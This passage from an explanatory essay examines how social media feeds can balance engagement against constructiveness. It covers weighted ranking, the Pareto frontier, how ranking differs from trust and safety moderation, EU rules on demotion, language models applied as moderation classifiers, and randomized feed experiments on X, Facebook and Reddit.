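The two classifiers then give identical results. At *w* = 0.5 the order is now the joke, the personal story, the insult thread and the local news. The original scores produce this order at a *w* of about 0.365. The original constructiveness scores were more spread out than the engagement scores, so a weight of 0.5 favoured constructiveness.

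The average and standard deviation should come from a large, fixed sample of posts. If the software standardized each batch separately, the mildest of 50 insults would get a high constructiveness score. A single viral post with an extremely high score can also inflate the standard deviation and leave the other posts with nearly identical scores, so it helps to cap extreme scores first.

El Malki and colleagues avoided the issue in Bonsai by combining each post's positions in several rankings instead of its scores. But positions don't reflect how far apart the posts' scores are. In Dana's feed, the constructiveness ranking is the reverse of the engagement ranking, so all four posts tie at *w* = 0.5.

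Standardized scores also let a company estimate which weight would bring the most users back. In the model by Cunningham, *a* is the correlation between a post's engagement score and its effect on retention, *b* is the same for its quality score, and *c* is the correlation between engagement and quality. The best weights are then in the ratio:

engagement : quality = (*a* − *cb*) : (*b* − *ca*)

Suppose *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.2. If engaging posts tend to be slightly worse, with *c* at −0.2, the ratio is 0.34 to 0.26 and *w* is 0.43. If they tend to be slightly better, with *c* at 0.2, the ratio is 0.26 to 0.14 and *w* is 0.35. Quality needs more weight when it conflicts with engagement, because ranking by engagement then doesn't move good posts up.

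The model assumes that scores follow a bell curve. The company's goal is retention, but a town that wants informed voters might choose a higher *w*, and sliders let users set it themselves.

### Posts that aren't about politics

A constructiveness classifier measures qualities such as giving reasons and asking questions, which don't apply to a photo of a puppy, so it might score the photo 0.05. If the photo's engagement score is 0.80, its total at *w* = 0.5 is 0.425, which puts it below the insult thread, even though hardly anyone would call the photo worse than the insults.

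The puppy photo can keep its usual score if constructive posts get a bonus on top of theirs, as in the sample specification for the town budget. In this weighted sum, however, its score of 0.80 would rank it above every budget post. The software could instead give the photo the average constructiveness of the budget posts, 0.525, which would bring its total to 0.66, just below the personal story.

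It could also leave the puppy where it was and rearrange only the budget posts around it. The puppy comes second by engagement alone, so at *w* = 0.5 Dana would see the personal story, the puppy, the local news, the joke and the insult thread. One feed in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge did something similar, replacing posts about political or social issues only with other such posts, in the same positions. Stray and colleagues report that the classifier used to identify those posts was 89 per cent accurate on X posts not used in its training, so some posts would still have been misclassified.

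### Reordering, replacing and inserting posts

Each of these rules can rank only the posts it is given. Suppose the platform sends Dana only the insult thread and the joke, while the personal story is available elsewhere.

| Method | What Dana could see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder | Joke, insult thread | It can't show her anything better than the joke. |
| Replace | Personal story, joke | She loses a post that she might have wanted. |
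| Insert | Personal story, insult thread, joke | The insult thread is still there. |

Reordering changes a feed the least and needs no outside supply of posts. The two feeds that used Jigsaw's attributes worked this way. On X and Reddit, the software rearranged the first 50 posts. Facebook delivers posts in groups of five, so to avoid a long wait, the software rearranged ten posts and then another 35. Advertisements and posts without text stayed where they were.

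These feeds had no engagement term, which is equivalent to setting *w* to 1. On average, posts moved by about 30 per cent of the list's length, close to the third that a random shuffle would produce. Engagement still shaped both feeds, because each platform had already chosen which posts to send.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, explain why a browser extension can demote bad posts more easily than it can promote good ones. It can hold back a hostile post until the user has scrolled past 100 others, but it can't promote a post the platform never sent. A platform has a similar problem if the step that gathers posts for ranking ignores constructiveness, because a good post left out at that step never receives a score.

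An outside tool usually can't see the platform's engagement scores either. In *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection*, Bayiz, Amini and Topcu (2026) use posts' positions in the feed instead. Their method looks for the order that puts credible posts where users are likely to see them while moving posts as few places as possible. They tested it on simulated feeds of 50 posts from X, ranked by likes. For users who read about five posts, the results were within 4 per cent of what was possible with the original scores. The gap was wider for users who read about 20.

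Replacing posts can give Dana better ones without making her feed longer or more political. But a replaced post might be from a friend, and Stray and colleagues suspect that some of their experimental feeds removed posts that people valued.

Inserting posts doesn't remove any from the feed, but somebody has to find the new posts and keep them current. One team added stories from 95 news organizations, drawing half from moderate sources and a quarter each from the left and the right, and capped them at 15 per cent of a user's daily posts. Another shortened the maximum age of its posts from five days to one after the 2024 election, so that people wouldn't see posts written before the result. This second team gave all its users posts from the same national pool and later filtered out local politics, so its feed would have done little to help Dana's town.

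### The Pareto frontier

An outcome is on the Pareto frontier if any improvement on one goal would make it worse on another. For a feed, the two goals might be total engagement and average constructiveness. Bayiz and colleagues point out that sorting posts by a weighted sum of the two scores gives an order on the frontier, and the weight determines where it falls.

However, a weighted sum can miss some points on the frontier. If Dana reads only one post, the local news is on the frontier because no other post beats it on both scores. No value of *w* puts the local news first, but a cut-off of 0.50 does.

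*Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (2020) estimated the frontier, meaning the highest average quality attainable at each level of engagement, for 39,817 YouTube videos. Giving up 0.1 per cent of the highest possible engagement raised average quality by 1.1 per cent, and each further gain in quality required giving up more engagement. According to the paper, this estimate is probably optimistic because the prediction models had been trained on the same videos. In Cunningham's model, a better classifier pushes the frontier outwards, so a platform can get more quality for the same loss of engagement.

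A platform is inside the frontier if it could do better on one goal without doing worse on the other. Suppose Dana's feed ranked a chain letter that scores 0.50 for engagement and 0.20 for constructiveness above the local news. Swapping the two would improve the feed on both goals.

Facebook appears to have been in this position. From 2017 it counted an angry reaction as five likes, and its data scientists later found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and toxic posts. It cut the weight in stages, to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their level of activity did not change, according to an internal document cited by Merrill and Oremus. Stray and colleagues also argue that nobody can assume every platform is on the frontier, because people spent more time on X with most of the experimental feeds in the Prosocial Ranking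 Challenge. This is weaker evidence than the Facebook case, because time spent is only a rough guide to what a company wants.

LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, used an outside company's recommendation engine, whose workings its team could not see. In early tests, people shown the engine's recommendations clicked 20 to 30 per cent more often than a comparison group. In *Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW*, a team member explains that the engine did this by showing people the most clickbait-like posts. Counting votes didn't help, because readers voted for those posts at least as often as for others.

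The team made the engine rotate its recommendations and imposed a nearly strict quota by age. Half the recommended posts had to be more than a year old, 30 per cent between 30 days and a year old, and 20 per cent less than 30 days old. Clicks fell, but the team kept the quota because it preferred the posts people now saw. Age is a crude stand-in for quality, and the team judged the improvement largely by looking through the recommendations. But the quota let the team change what the engine showed without access to its scores.

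## How such filters differ from trust and safety work

Trust and safety work, also called integrity work, means writing and enforcing a platform's rules on harmful content and conduct. Its staff decide whether a post may stay up and how freely it may spread. An intent-based filter ranks the posts that may stay up by how well they serve the feed's purpose. Even so, halving an insult's score in the value model has much the same effect on the post as a moderator's decision to demote it.

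### From rule to appeal

Trust and safety work starts with a written policy, which can be long. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted about 3,000 words in Bluesky's moderation policy, 9,400 in X's, 10,600 in TikTok's and 26,300 in Meta's. Four fifths of Meta's text covers the details of enforcement.

Suppose somebody replies to a councillor, "Vote for the bus cuts and I'll burn your house down." A classifier may catch the reply, or the councillor may report it. Classifiers are now the first line of moderation on almost all major platforms, according to *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026). Human moderators mostly review unclear cases and appeals, or label posts to train the classifiers.

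The platform then chooses a remedy. *Do Not Recommend?* (Gillespie, 2022) lists several besides removing the post or suspending its author. A platform can hide the post from some age groups or countries, add a label or warning, cut off the author's income, record a strike against the account, or show the post to fewer people. It may also tell the author what it did and offer an appeal. For the threat to the councillor, removal is the obvious choice.

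Platforms don't always enforce their own written rules. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets posted on one day in September 2022, shortly before Elon Musk bought Twitter. Five months later, 80 per cent of the hateful tweets were still online. Scams were 29 percentage points more likely to have disappeared than neutral tweets. The difference between hateful tweets, including violent ones, and neutral tweets was too small to distinguish from chance.

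### Borderline posts

Platforms also demote posts that come close to breaking a rule, which YouTube and Facebook call "borderline" content. In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would cut back recommendations of such videos and of harmful misinformation, such as phony miracle cures and claims that the earth is flat. People could still find the videos by searching. Later that year YouTube reported that Americans were spending 70 per cent less time watching recommended videos of this kind from channels they didn't subscribe to. Gillespie cites the objection that outsiders can hardly check such a figure, because YouTube also decides which videos count as borderline.

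A platform can demote a video in several ways. If it leaves the video out when gathering candidates, nobody will see it as a recommendation, however far they scroll. If it only lowers the video's rank, people whose history closely matches the video may still see it. It can also apply either method to only some users, such as younger ones.

Facebook publicly defended demoting these posts instead of removing them by citing Zuckerberg's claim that engagement rises near any limit. Platform staff also gave Gillespie the less flattering reason that demotion carries less political risk than removal. Gillespie adds that the company can keep making money from people who seek the posts out.

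Facebook seems to use the same classifiers for both purposes, removing the posts with the highest scores and demoting those just below. A post may score just below the limit for removal because it is clearly mild, in which case demoting it may be a reasonable permanent answer. But it may also score there because the software can't determine whether it is vicious or innocent, in which case somebody should read it.

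This practice is the closest trust and safety comes to an intent-based filter, since both push down posts that break no rule. YouTube even trained its raters with the manual Google uses to judge the quality of search results. But a borderline policy measures how close a post is to something forbidden, so it doesn't affect the order of posts that are not close to it.

### The two compared

| | Trust and safety | Intent-based filter |
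|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Is this forbidden? | Is this worth showing? |
| Unit judged | A post, an account or a network of accounts | A post compared with others that could take its place |
| Share of posts affected | Usually a few per cent or less | Potentially all of them |
| Cost of an error | High for one author | Low for each post, but spread over many |
| Who sets the standard | Lawmakers and the company | The company, a panel or the user |
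| Notice to the author | Common, and often a legal duty in the EU | Rare |
| Measure of success | Fewer people see forbidden content | The feed achieves its purpose |

An informative post can still break a platform's rules. Suppose a resident explains the bus cuts, cites page 12 and ends with the home address of the councillor who proposed them. The post would get a boost under the sample specification for the town's feed, but moderators would have to remove it.

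Moderators also look for patterns across posts. If fifty accounts praise the budget in the same polite sentence, no single post breaks a rule, but the accounts may all belong to one person. A filter that scores each post separately would miss this. It does compare posts when ranking them, so a local news story can drop from second place to fifth when three better stories appear.

Majumdar and colleagues judged that 2.7 per cent of 1,000 randomly sampled Bluesky posts broke Bluesky's rules. By contrast, the feeds that used Jigsaw's attributes in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge reordered posts almost as thoroughly as a random shuffle would.

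Because a filter affects so many posts, its small errors add up. Suppose a moderator wrongly removes five posts that would have had 1,000 readers each, while a filter biased against a local dialect reduces the audience of 1,000 posts by 100 readers each. The moderator's mistakes prevent 5,000 views and the filter's prevent 100,000. The people whose posts were removed will probably complain, but those whose posts lost readers may never notice.

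Users can have more say over a filter than over trust and safety rules. On MySky, Dana can turn constructiveness down if she finds it dull. No platform would let her opt out of the ban on threats, because the ban also protects the councillor.

If moderators removed the resident's post about the 5.40 bus, she would normally expect a message. If a filter moved it from third place to thirtieth in her neighbours' feeds, she would probably hear nothing. A platform that notified users each time a post changed position would send billions of messages.

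For trust and safety, Shiffman suggests measuring the share of all views that go to rule-breaking posts and the number of people who see several such posts. The moderators of a town feed could score perfectly on both measures, but the filter would still have failed if residents had no idea what the town budget contains.

### How intent enters safety rules

Some safety rules depend on the author's intent. Moderators can't observe intent directly, so they look for evidence of it in what the author does. The cases in the table are invented.

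| Rule | Purpose that matters | Evidence moderators can use | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | To distress someone or drive them away | Repeated messages, requests to stop, calls for others to join in | "Still awake?" sent to a councillor every night for a month |
| Incitement | To get other people to commit violence | A target, a time or place, and an audience that might act | "Bring petrol to the shelter at nine" |
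| Coordinated deception | To mislead people about who is speaking | Shared devices, accounts created together, identical wording | Fifty "residents" run by one campaign consultant |

The words alone would often not be enough. "Still awake?" is harmless between friends, and each of the fifty residents might sound sincere. Moderators can look at message histories and account records, which are not available to a classifier given only the text of a post.

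Reclaimed slurs, which the insulted group uses for itself, show how hard the judgment is when such evidence is missing. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language models and moderation systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the targeted community had judged whether each use was hateful or reclaimed. No system reliably agreed with them, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. The models were fairly old, including GPT-4o, so newer ones may do better. But the annotators had been told to assume that the author belonged to the group, which a moderator often can't know.

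### Why a filter can act on weaker evidence

Ranking a harmless post lower does less damage than removing it. Suppose 100 people would read a post that may be hateful, and each reading prevented counts as a gain of 1 if the post is hateful and a loss of 1 if it is harmless. Wrongly removing the post also deletes the discussion under it and may put a strike on the author's record, which counts as a further loss of 300. On these invented numbers, removal does more good than harm only if the post is more than 80 per cent likely to be hateful. Ranking the post lower so that half as many people read it avoids the further loss, so it does more good than harm above 50 per cent.

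Tonneau and colleagues found that automated tools are much better at this kind of ranking than at yes-or-no decisions. About half of all hateful tweets were among the 3.2 per cent of tweets with the highest scores. But no cut-off let the classifiers they tested catch most hateful tweets without also flagging many harmless ones, and GPT-5.1 had the same problem. Many false alarms were rude tweets that attacked no protected group, or tweets that quoted hatred to discuss it.

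That still isn't enough evidence to demote all of those tweets. Only 0.29 per cent of all tweets were hateful, so roughly one in 22 of the high-scoring tweets would be hateful. Demoting the whole group would be justified only if showing a hateful tweet did more than 21 times as much harm as demoting a harmless one. This may be true of a call to burn down a refugee shelter, but it seems unlikely for a sneer. The researchers recommend having people review the highest-scoring tweets first. A ranking system could also make the penalty grow with the score, so that weak evidence lowers a post by only a place or two.

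Another advantage of a filter for constructive content is that it doesn't require proof that an author meant harm. It can rank the jibe below the explainer because Dana learns more about the budget from the explainer.

### Two posts in both systems

Suppose someone posts, "Anyone voting yes is a selfish idiot who has never been on a bus." The post is hostile but legal. It threatens nobody, and hate speech rules don't usually protect yes voters as a group, so most moderators would leave it up. Bluesky's moderators might label it "rude". A classifier could still mistake it for hate speech, since rude posts like this were the main source of false alarms in the study by Tonneau and colleagues.

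Under the town's sample specification, the post gets no points, so it is neither boosted nor penalized. Piccardi and colleagues' filter would demote it only if it expressed at least four of their eight factors and was about a party's supporters. Neither system would need to determine whether the author is sincere or just enjoys annoying people.

The second post reads, "I've been through the whole budget. Page 14 ends free school buses. What would you cut instead?" The post is polite and specific, but page 14 does not end free school buses. The sample specification still gives it three points, for a budget item, a source and a question, without anyone checking page 14, so the post gets a boost.

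Moderators may not help either, because a false claim about a school bus is usually lawful and the platform may have no rule against it. A Community Note could correct it, but perhaps not until after the vote. If the post gave the wrong date for the vote, moderators would have a stronger reason to remove it, since many platforms ban false information about how to vote.

The town could fix this by giving the point for a source only after a person, or a program with access to the budget, has checked it. Until then the post would stay up without a boost. Withholding a boost from an unchecked claim is easier to justify than deleting it.

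### Models that read the policy

Language models are bringing the two kinds of work closer together. A traditional safety classifier is trained on thousands of labelled posts, but not on the policy used to label them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a publicly downloadable model that takes the written policy as input with each post, then outputs a judgment and its reasoning. When the rules change, the team can edit the policy instead of training a new classifier.

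OpenAI says people can also use the model for labels unrelated to safety. A town could therefore run the same model twice, once with its rule on threats and once with its rubric for informative posts. The two runs would differ only in their instructions and in how the town used the answers.

The published accuracy figures are mixed. In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the larger version of the model took a strict test in which it had to apply several policies at once and get every label right, and it succeeded on 46.3 per cent of items. On two public collections, the model's F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of harmful items found, was 82.9 and 79.3 per cent. OpenAI adds that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that the model is too slow and expensive to run easily on every post.

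More recent models can outperform a working moderation system. Majumdar and colleagues gave several models Bluesky's policy and compared the models' answers with their own labels for the 1,000 random posts. They also scored the labels applied by Bluesky's own service.

| System | Flags that were right | Harmful posts found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 42% | 67% | 0.52 |
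| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 58% | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's service | 100% | 12% | 0.22 |

The sample contained only about 27 harmful posts, so these figures are rough. Gemini found about 18 of them and wrongly flagged about 15 harmless posts. It had by far the best F1 score, but a platform that deleted posts automatically might prefer Bluesky's service, which flagged no harmless posts. Gemini would be more useful for choosing posts for a person to review or for applying a small penalty.

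When the researchers added specific rules and exceptions to the short definitions, the models flagged about half as many posts and their F1 scores rose by up to 25 per cent. A constructiveness rubric should therefore include exceptions, such as for anger and quoted insults, as well as a definition.

However, models don't always follow the policy. Chance and Chang found that adding definitions of reclaimed and hateful use changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. *SingGuard* (2026) tested models with policies that differed from their usual standard of safety. One general model was right 94 per cent of the time when the policy allowed posts normally considered safe, but only 38 per cent when it forbade them. A model built for the task reached 57 per cent. A town with an unusual definition of "constructive" should therefore test whether the model applies it.

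Neumann and colleagues argue that even an accurate model should only assist people, because it can't take responsibility for a decision. They also worry that volunteer moderators will lose their knowledge of a community if they stop applying its rules themselves, and that communities may start writing rules that suit the model.

### Moderation since January 2025

When Meta announced its switch to Community Notes in January 2025, it also said it would wait for a user's report before acting on less serious violations. It planned to end most demotions of posts that its software only predicted might break a rule, and to require more confidence for the rest. Meta was giving up much of its demotion of borderline posts, the practice that most resembles an intent-based filter. Neumann and colleagues say that both Meta and X have reduced enforcement in the name of free speech.

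Companies have also been replacing human reviewers with software. Tonneau and colleagues argue that this harms free expression as well as safety, because software working alone leaves more hatred online and removes more legitimate posts. They estimate that using software to choose tweets for people to review could prevent 80 per cent of exposure to hateful tweets in English, at a cost of about 1.3 per cent of Twitter's annual revenue. Their simulation measures exposure by early likes and other engagement, so the real cost could differ.

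When platforms remove fewer posts, ranking has more influence over what people see. If a platform stops removing mild abuse, for example, someone still has to decide whether to rank it above local news.

### What EU law requires

The Digital Services Act treats some demotions as moderation. Under the text published by the Council of the EU, a platform that demotes a post because it is illegal or breaks the platform's terms must give the author a clear statement of reasons. The statement must describe the facts, the rule, any use of automation in the decision and how to challenge it. Authors then have at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform can't leave complaint decisions entirely to software. Authors can also take the dispute to an independent body, though its decision isn't binding. Small companies are exempt from the complaint rules but must still give authors a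 statement of reasons.

A Dutch court has applied the Act to shadow banning (making posts less visible without telling their author). According to *Shadow bans* (Horten, 2024), the ruling covers shadow banning when a platform uses it for moderation, and Britain's Online Safety Act lacks similar safeguards.

The duty to give reasons probably doesn't cover most intent-based filters. Leerssen (2023) argues in *An end to shadow banning?* that the law can regulate demotion if it defines demotion as a later adjustment to an engagement-based score, but that this definition leaves out the power platforms exercise through the general design of their ranking. Suppose a platform's terms of service forbid insults. If the platform calculates an engagement score for the insult thread and then halves the score under that rule, the author should get a notice. But if constructiveness is one term in the value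 model from the start, the thread can lose just as many readers without any individual decision to explain. A company could therefore avoid sending notices by turning its penalties into ranking terms.

Other duties do apply to ranking. Platforms must explain why their main ranking criteria matter as much as they do, and if they offer several ways of ranking posts, they must let users switch between them easily within the feed. Very large platforms must also offer a ranking option that doesn't use profiling. That option could include a constructiveness score that is the same for everyone, but not Dana's predicted clicks.

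The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta over these settings in 2025. Facebook and Instagram users could choose a feed without profiling, but the apps switched back to the profiled feed whenever users reopened them. In October an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the option easy for Dutch users to find and to preserve their choice. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that Meta made the changes in January 2026 and lost its appeal in March. By late May Meta had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. The order does not cover users in other EU countries, and Fabbri notes that the European Commission has not yet explained in detail how platforms should design these settings.

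### Could ranking replace removal?

Supporters of ranking can argue that it makes removal less necessary. A furious post that reaches ten people does less damage than one that reaches ten million, and its author can still speak. If posts that nearly break the rules stop attracting large audiences, people also have less reason to write them. Tonneau and colleagues also suggest reducing posts' visibility to limit exposure without broader censorship. But Twitter's policy already allowed it to demote posts in 2022, and they found no sign that the policy had limited the reach of violent hatred.

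Critics answer that ranking lets a company censor people without their knowledge. People can notice that a post has been removed, but a demoted post looks like one that few people liked. Gillespie points out that a post has no normal reach to compare against, because its audience depends on who saw it first, what else was in the news and many other things. The woman who posted about the 5.40 bus can't tell whether a filter or a football match is the reason she reached 40 neighbours instead of 400. Gillespie also expects groups that already struggle to be heard to suffer most.

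Publishing the rubric only partly solves this, since she still would not know how the software had applied it to her. A platform could show each author their post's score and the features the software found, and let them ask for a person to check the score. This would also help people game the rubric, for example by adding a page number to every post. For a feed that shapes how a town votes, the transparency is probably worth the added gaming.

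Constructiveness filters and trust and safety work cannot replace each other. A threat to burn down a councillor's house does its damage even if only the councillor reads it, so ranking it last would not be enough. Moderators can remove the threat, but they have no rule for choosing between an explainer and a post about a puppy. Combining the two jobs would also create bad incentives. If a company could quietly rank threats lower, it might stop paying people to remove them. Treating low constructiveness as an offence would end up punishing users for dull posts.

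## Testing whether a new ranking helps

A constructive feed can apply its rubric perfectly and still leave readers as hostile or as poorly informed as before. Its builders can't learn much about its effects by comparing people who choose it with people who don't, since someone who turns up the constructiveness on MySky probably disliked quarrels already. The builders need to run a randomized experiment, assigning people to the new ranking or the old one at random so that the two groups start out alike on average.

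Platforms run such experiments constantly. Outsiders used to need a company's help to change a feed, but several teams have now managed without it.

### How outsiders change a feed

Suppose Dana joins a test and installs the researchers' extension in her browser. When she opens X on her computer, X sends the browser a batch of posts. The extension intercepts them before they appear and sends their text to the researchers' server. The server scores the posts, reorders them and returns the list, which the browser displays as if it had come from X. Dana's neighbour is in the control group, so his posts also go through the server but come back in X's order.

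Sending a feed to a server and back takes time, and people may use a slow feed less whatever it contains. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues had the server take 500 milliseconds to return every feed, including the control group's. They added the delay gradually over each person's first two weeks and left the ranking unchanged during that time so they could record how people normally used the sites.

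An extension like this doesn't work in phone apps. Martin Saveski, who helped design one for X, says in Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization* that a version for apps would be technically harder, but that the team is exploring it. The method also leaves out anyone who won't let researchers alter their feed. Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist, warns in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* (2025) that the people who agree may not resemble other users.

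### What to decide in advance

If researchers measure 20 unrelated outcomes of a feed that has no effect, about one will pass the usual 5 per cent test for statistical significance by chance. To avoid mistaking that result for a real effect, they can preregister the study by filing a public plan of what they will measure and how they will analyse it. The table shows what the designers of the invented town budget feed might decide before they begin.

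| Decision | Example for the town's feed |
|---|---|
| Check that the feed changed | Share of the first 20 budget posts that meet the rubric |
| Main outcome | Correct answers to ten questions about the budget |
| Possible side effects | Warmth towards people on the other side of the vote, and satisfaction with the feed |
| Use | Minutes per day, and the share of people still using the feed at the end |
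| Who counts | Everyone assigned to either feed, including those who stop using it |
| Groups to report separately | Bus passengers and drivers |
| Length | Eight weeks, with the last survey just before the vote |
| Smallest gain worth having | Half a question out of ten |

The first row is there because a test can't show whether informative posts help if the feed barely changed. But it would be a poor main outcome, because a filter that promotes informative posts will put more of them near the top almost by definition, and residents may still scroll past them.

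Stray and colleagues registered a plan with ten primary outcomes but had to depart from it in several places. A software fault ruined one measure of engagement, and they merged two outcomes that came from the same questionnaire. They also dropped Jigsaw's "nuance" score from their feeds after finding that it mostly measured comment length. The original plan is public, so readers can judge these changes for themselves.

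### Ten days on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested their filter for antidemocratic and hostile political posts during the 2024 presidential campaign. Their study, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, appeared in *Science* in November 2025. They recruited American Democrats and Republicans whose For You feeds on X were at least 5 per cent political, and 1,256 of them finished the study.

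The software did not change anyone's feed for the first three days. It then ran two experiments at the same time for seven days, each with its own control group. In one, it moved an average of 85 flagged posts per person per day far down the feed. In the other, it added about 11 flagged posts a day, taken from other participants' feeds and matched to the reader's politics.

Participants rated their warmth towards the other party before the experiment and the day after it. They also answered short questions that the software placed among the posts. All ratings in the table use scales from 0 to 100, and the changes are relative to the control groups.

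| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| People who finished | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to flagged posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, the day after | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth towards the other party, while scrolling | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, while scrolling | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, while scrolling | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The margins of error are wide. According to Piccardi and colleagues, the gain of 2.11 degrees could plausibly be as low as 0.15 or as high as 4.06. But the two experiments used separate groups of people, and each group moved in the direction the researchers expected, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The researchers detected no difference between how Democrats and Republicans responded.

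Removing nine tenths of the flagged posts from the feed had about as large an effect on people as adding less than a quarter. This may be a coincidence, given the margins of error, or the added posts may have had more effect because they suited the reader's politics. Either way, doubling the change to a feed may not double the effect on its readers.

The effects on anger and sadness appeared only while people were scrolling. When the researchers asked the next day how people had felt on social media over the past week, the groups gave similar answers. Neither experiment made people calmer or more excited.

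Going by the long-term trend, hostility between the American parties takes about three years to grow by two degrees. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but nobody checked whether the experiment's two-degree effect lasted, as the national change has, after participants removed the browser extension. Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, a psychologist, told Scientific American that the effects might fade or build up over time. The timing was also unusual, since participants were using X in the weeks after Joe Biden's withdrawal from the race and an attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, as ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart* notes.

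The filter's effect on engagement is less clear. The summary of the team's 2024 preprint reported no significant change in visits, time spent, or the share of posts that people liked or reposted, but the published version's summary omits this finding. According to ScienceBlog, people who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, although they responded to a slightly larger share of what they saw. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* also reports a small drop in time and likes. A company considering this filter should therefore expect some drop in time spent and likes, at least at first.

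Unlike this experiment, the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram detected no change in polarization. They changed the order of the whole feed or the sources people saw, while this one singled out hostile posts. Walter Quattrociocchi, another computer scientist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, thinks this explains why the results differed. That is a reasonable guess, though the platforms, years and methods also differed.

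### Six months on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested five new feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. The final sample had 9,386 people, about two in seven of whom were in the control group. A panel of academics helped choose three of the feeds through a competition, and the organizers picked the other two, which were based on Jigsaw's attributes.

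Following their registered plan, Stray and colleagues first pooled all five feeds and compared them with the control group. They measured polarization by combining the feeling thermometer with questions about how comfortable people were having friends in each party. Polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations relative to the control group. If the feeds had no effect, a difference that large would turn up about 2 per cent of the time.

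On the thermometer alone, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40. This change just misses statistical significance at the usual 5 per cent level. The team compares it with the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, but Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth towards the other party. In the Challenge, people seem to have become slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, by about the same amount. Someone who wants less hostility might count only the increased warmth towards the other party as progress.

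The feeds had no detectable effect on well-being, empathy with the other party, support for political violence or beliefs about the other side's support for it. They also didn't improve people's knowledge of the news, which the team tested with recent headlines, some altered to be false. Even the feed that added news stories made no detectable difference to this knowledge. General trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

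People's experience of the platforms got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. The researchers asked people whether, in the past two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection on each site, learned something useful, seen something bad for the world or had an experience that affected them negatively. A strict correction for testing ten primary outcomes would lower the threshold for statistical significance from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The worsening in experience would still be significant at that level, but the fall in polarization would not.

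In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the lead researcher suggests two reasons. The team hadn't tested the feeds on users beforehand, and reading more news about the other side may be depressing. A platform could fix the first problem more easily than the second.

The next table gives the results for each feed. Polarization and experience are in standard deviations, and time is in minutes per day. An asterisk marks a result that is significant at the 5 per cent level. The group sizes count everyone who kept the extension for a week, including a few who did not complete the first survey.

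| Feed | People | Polarization | Experience | Time on Facebook | Time on X | Time on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes bridging posts | 1,312 | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Promotes bridging posts and demotes toxic ones | 1,400 | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Adds posts that defy political stereotypes | 1,391 | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
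| Adds posts that both parties might value | 1,433 | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Adds news stories | 1,444 | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Stray and colleagues report that, across all feeds combined, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, 0.20 fewer on Reddit and 0.32 more on X. Participants averaged only about three minutes a day on X through the extension, so the increase was roughly a tenth. The researchers can't explain why the effect on X was in the opposite direction.

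These combined figures call for some caution because they are almost identical to the paper's figures for the two Jigsaw feeds alone, and a simple average of all five feeds gives a rise on X of only 0.13 minutes. The feed of posts that both parties might value clearly reduced time on X. The experiment shows that a less polarizing feed need not drive people away from every platform, but a company couldn't count on gaining time from any feed of this kind.

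### Who stayed in the study

The Challenge lost people at every stage. The team contacted more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000 on recruitment. About 17,000 installed the extension, but only 9,386 kept it for a week and completed the first survey. The last survey, in January 2025, received 3,739 responses, but the plan had allowed for up to about 12,000. The researchers suspect that many people were confused about when they would be paid.

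Drop-out would bias the comparison if, for example, people who hated the other party left the new feeds but stayed in the control group. The team found no sign of this, since people in every group completed surveys at similar rates. The results may still not apply to people who wouldn't keep such an extension for months. The sample also leaned Democratic (62 per cent).

Everyone in the study did at least 30 per cent of their social media use on a computer, and the extension did not change the feeds on their phones. When the researchers left out everyone who had used X in the two weeks before the feeds changed, the estimated effect on polarization fell to 0.015 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. When they left out only the people who used X for more than five minutes a week, the estimate stayed at 0.027, so it is unclear whether the effect depends on X.

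The two Jigsaw feeds also reordered comments, but the other three did not. Readers in Saltz and colleagues' experiment found reordered comments more respectful, but they read them in a single sitting on a fixed page. The Challenge lasted for months but changed posts and comments together, so it can't show how much the comments contributed.

### How many people a test needs

Small effects require very large experiments. Suppose researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, using the usual 5 per cent test. If they simply compare the average answers of two equal groups, the number of people they need in each is:

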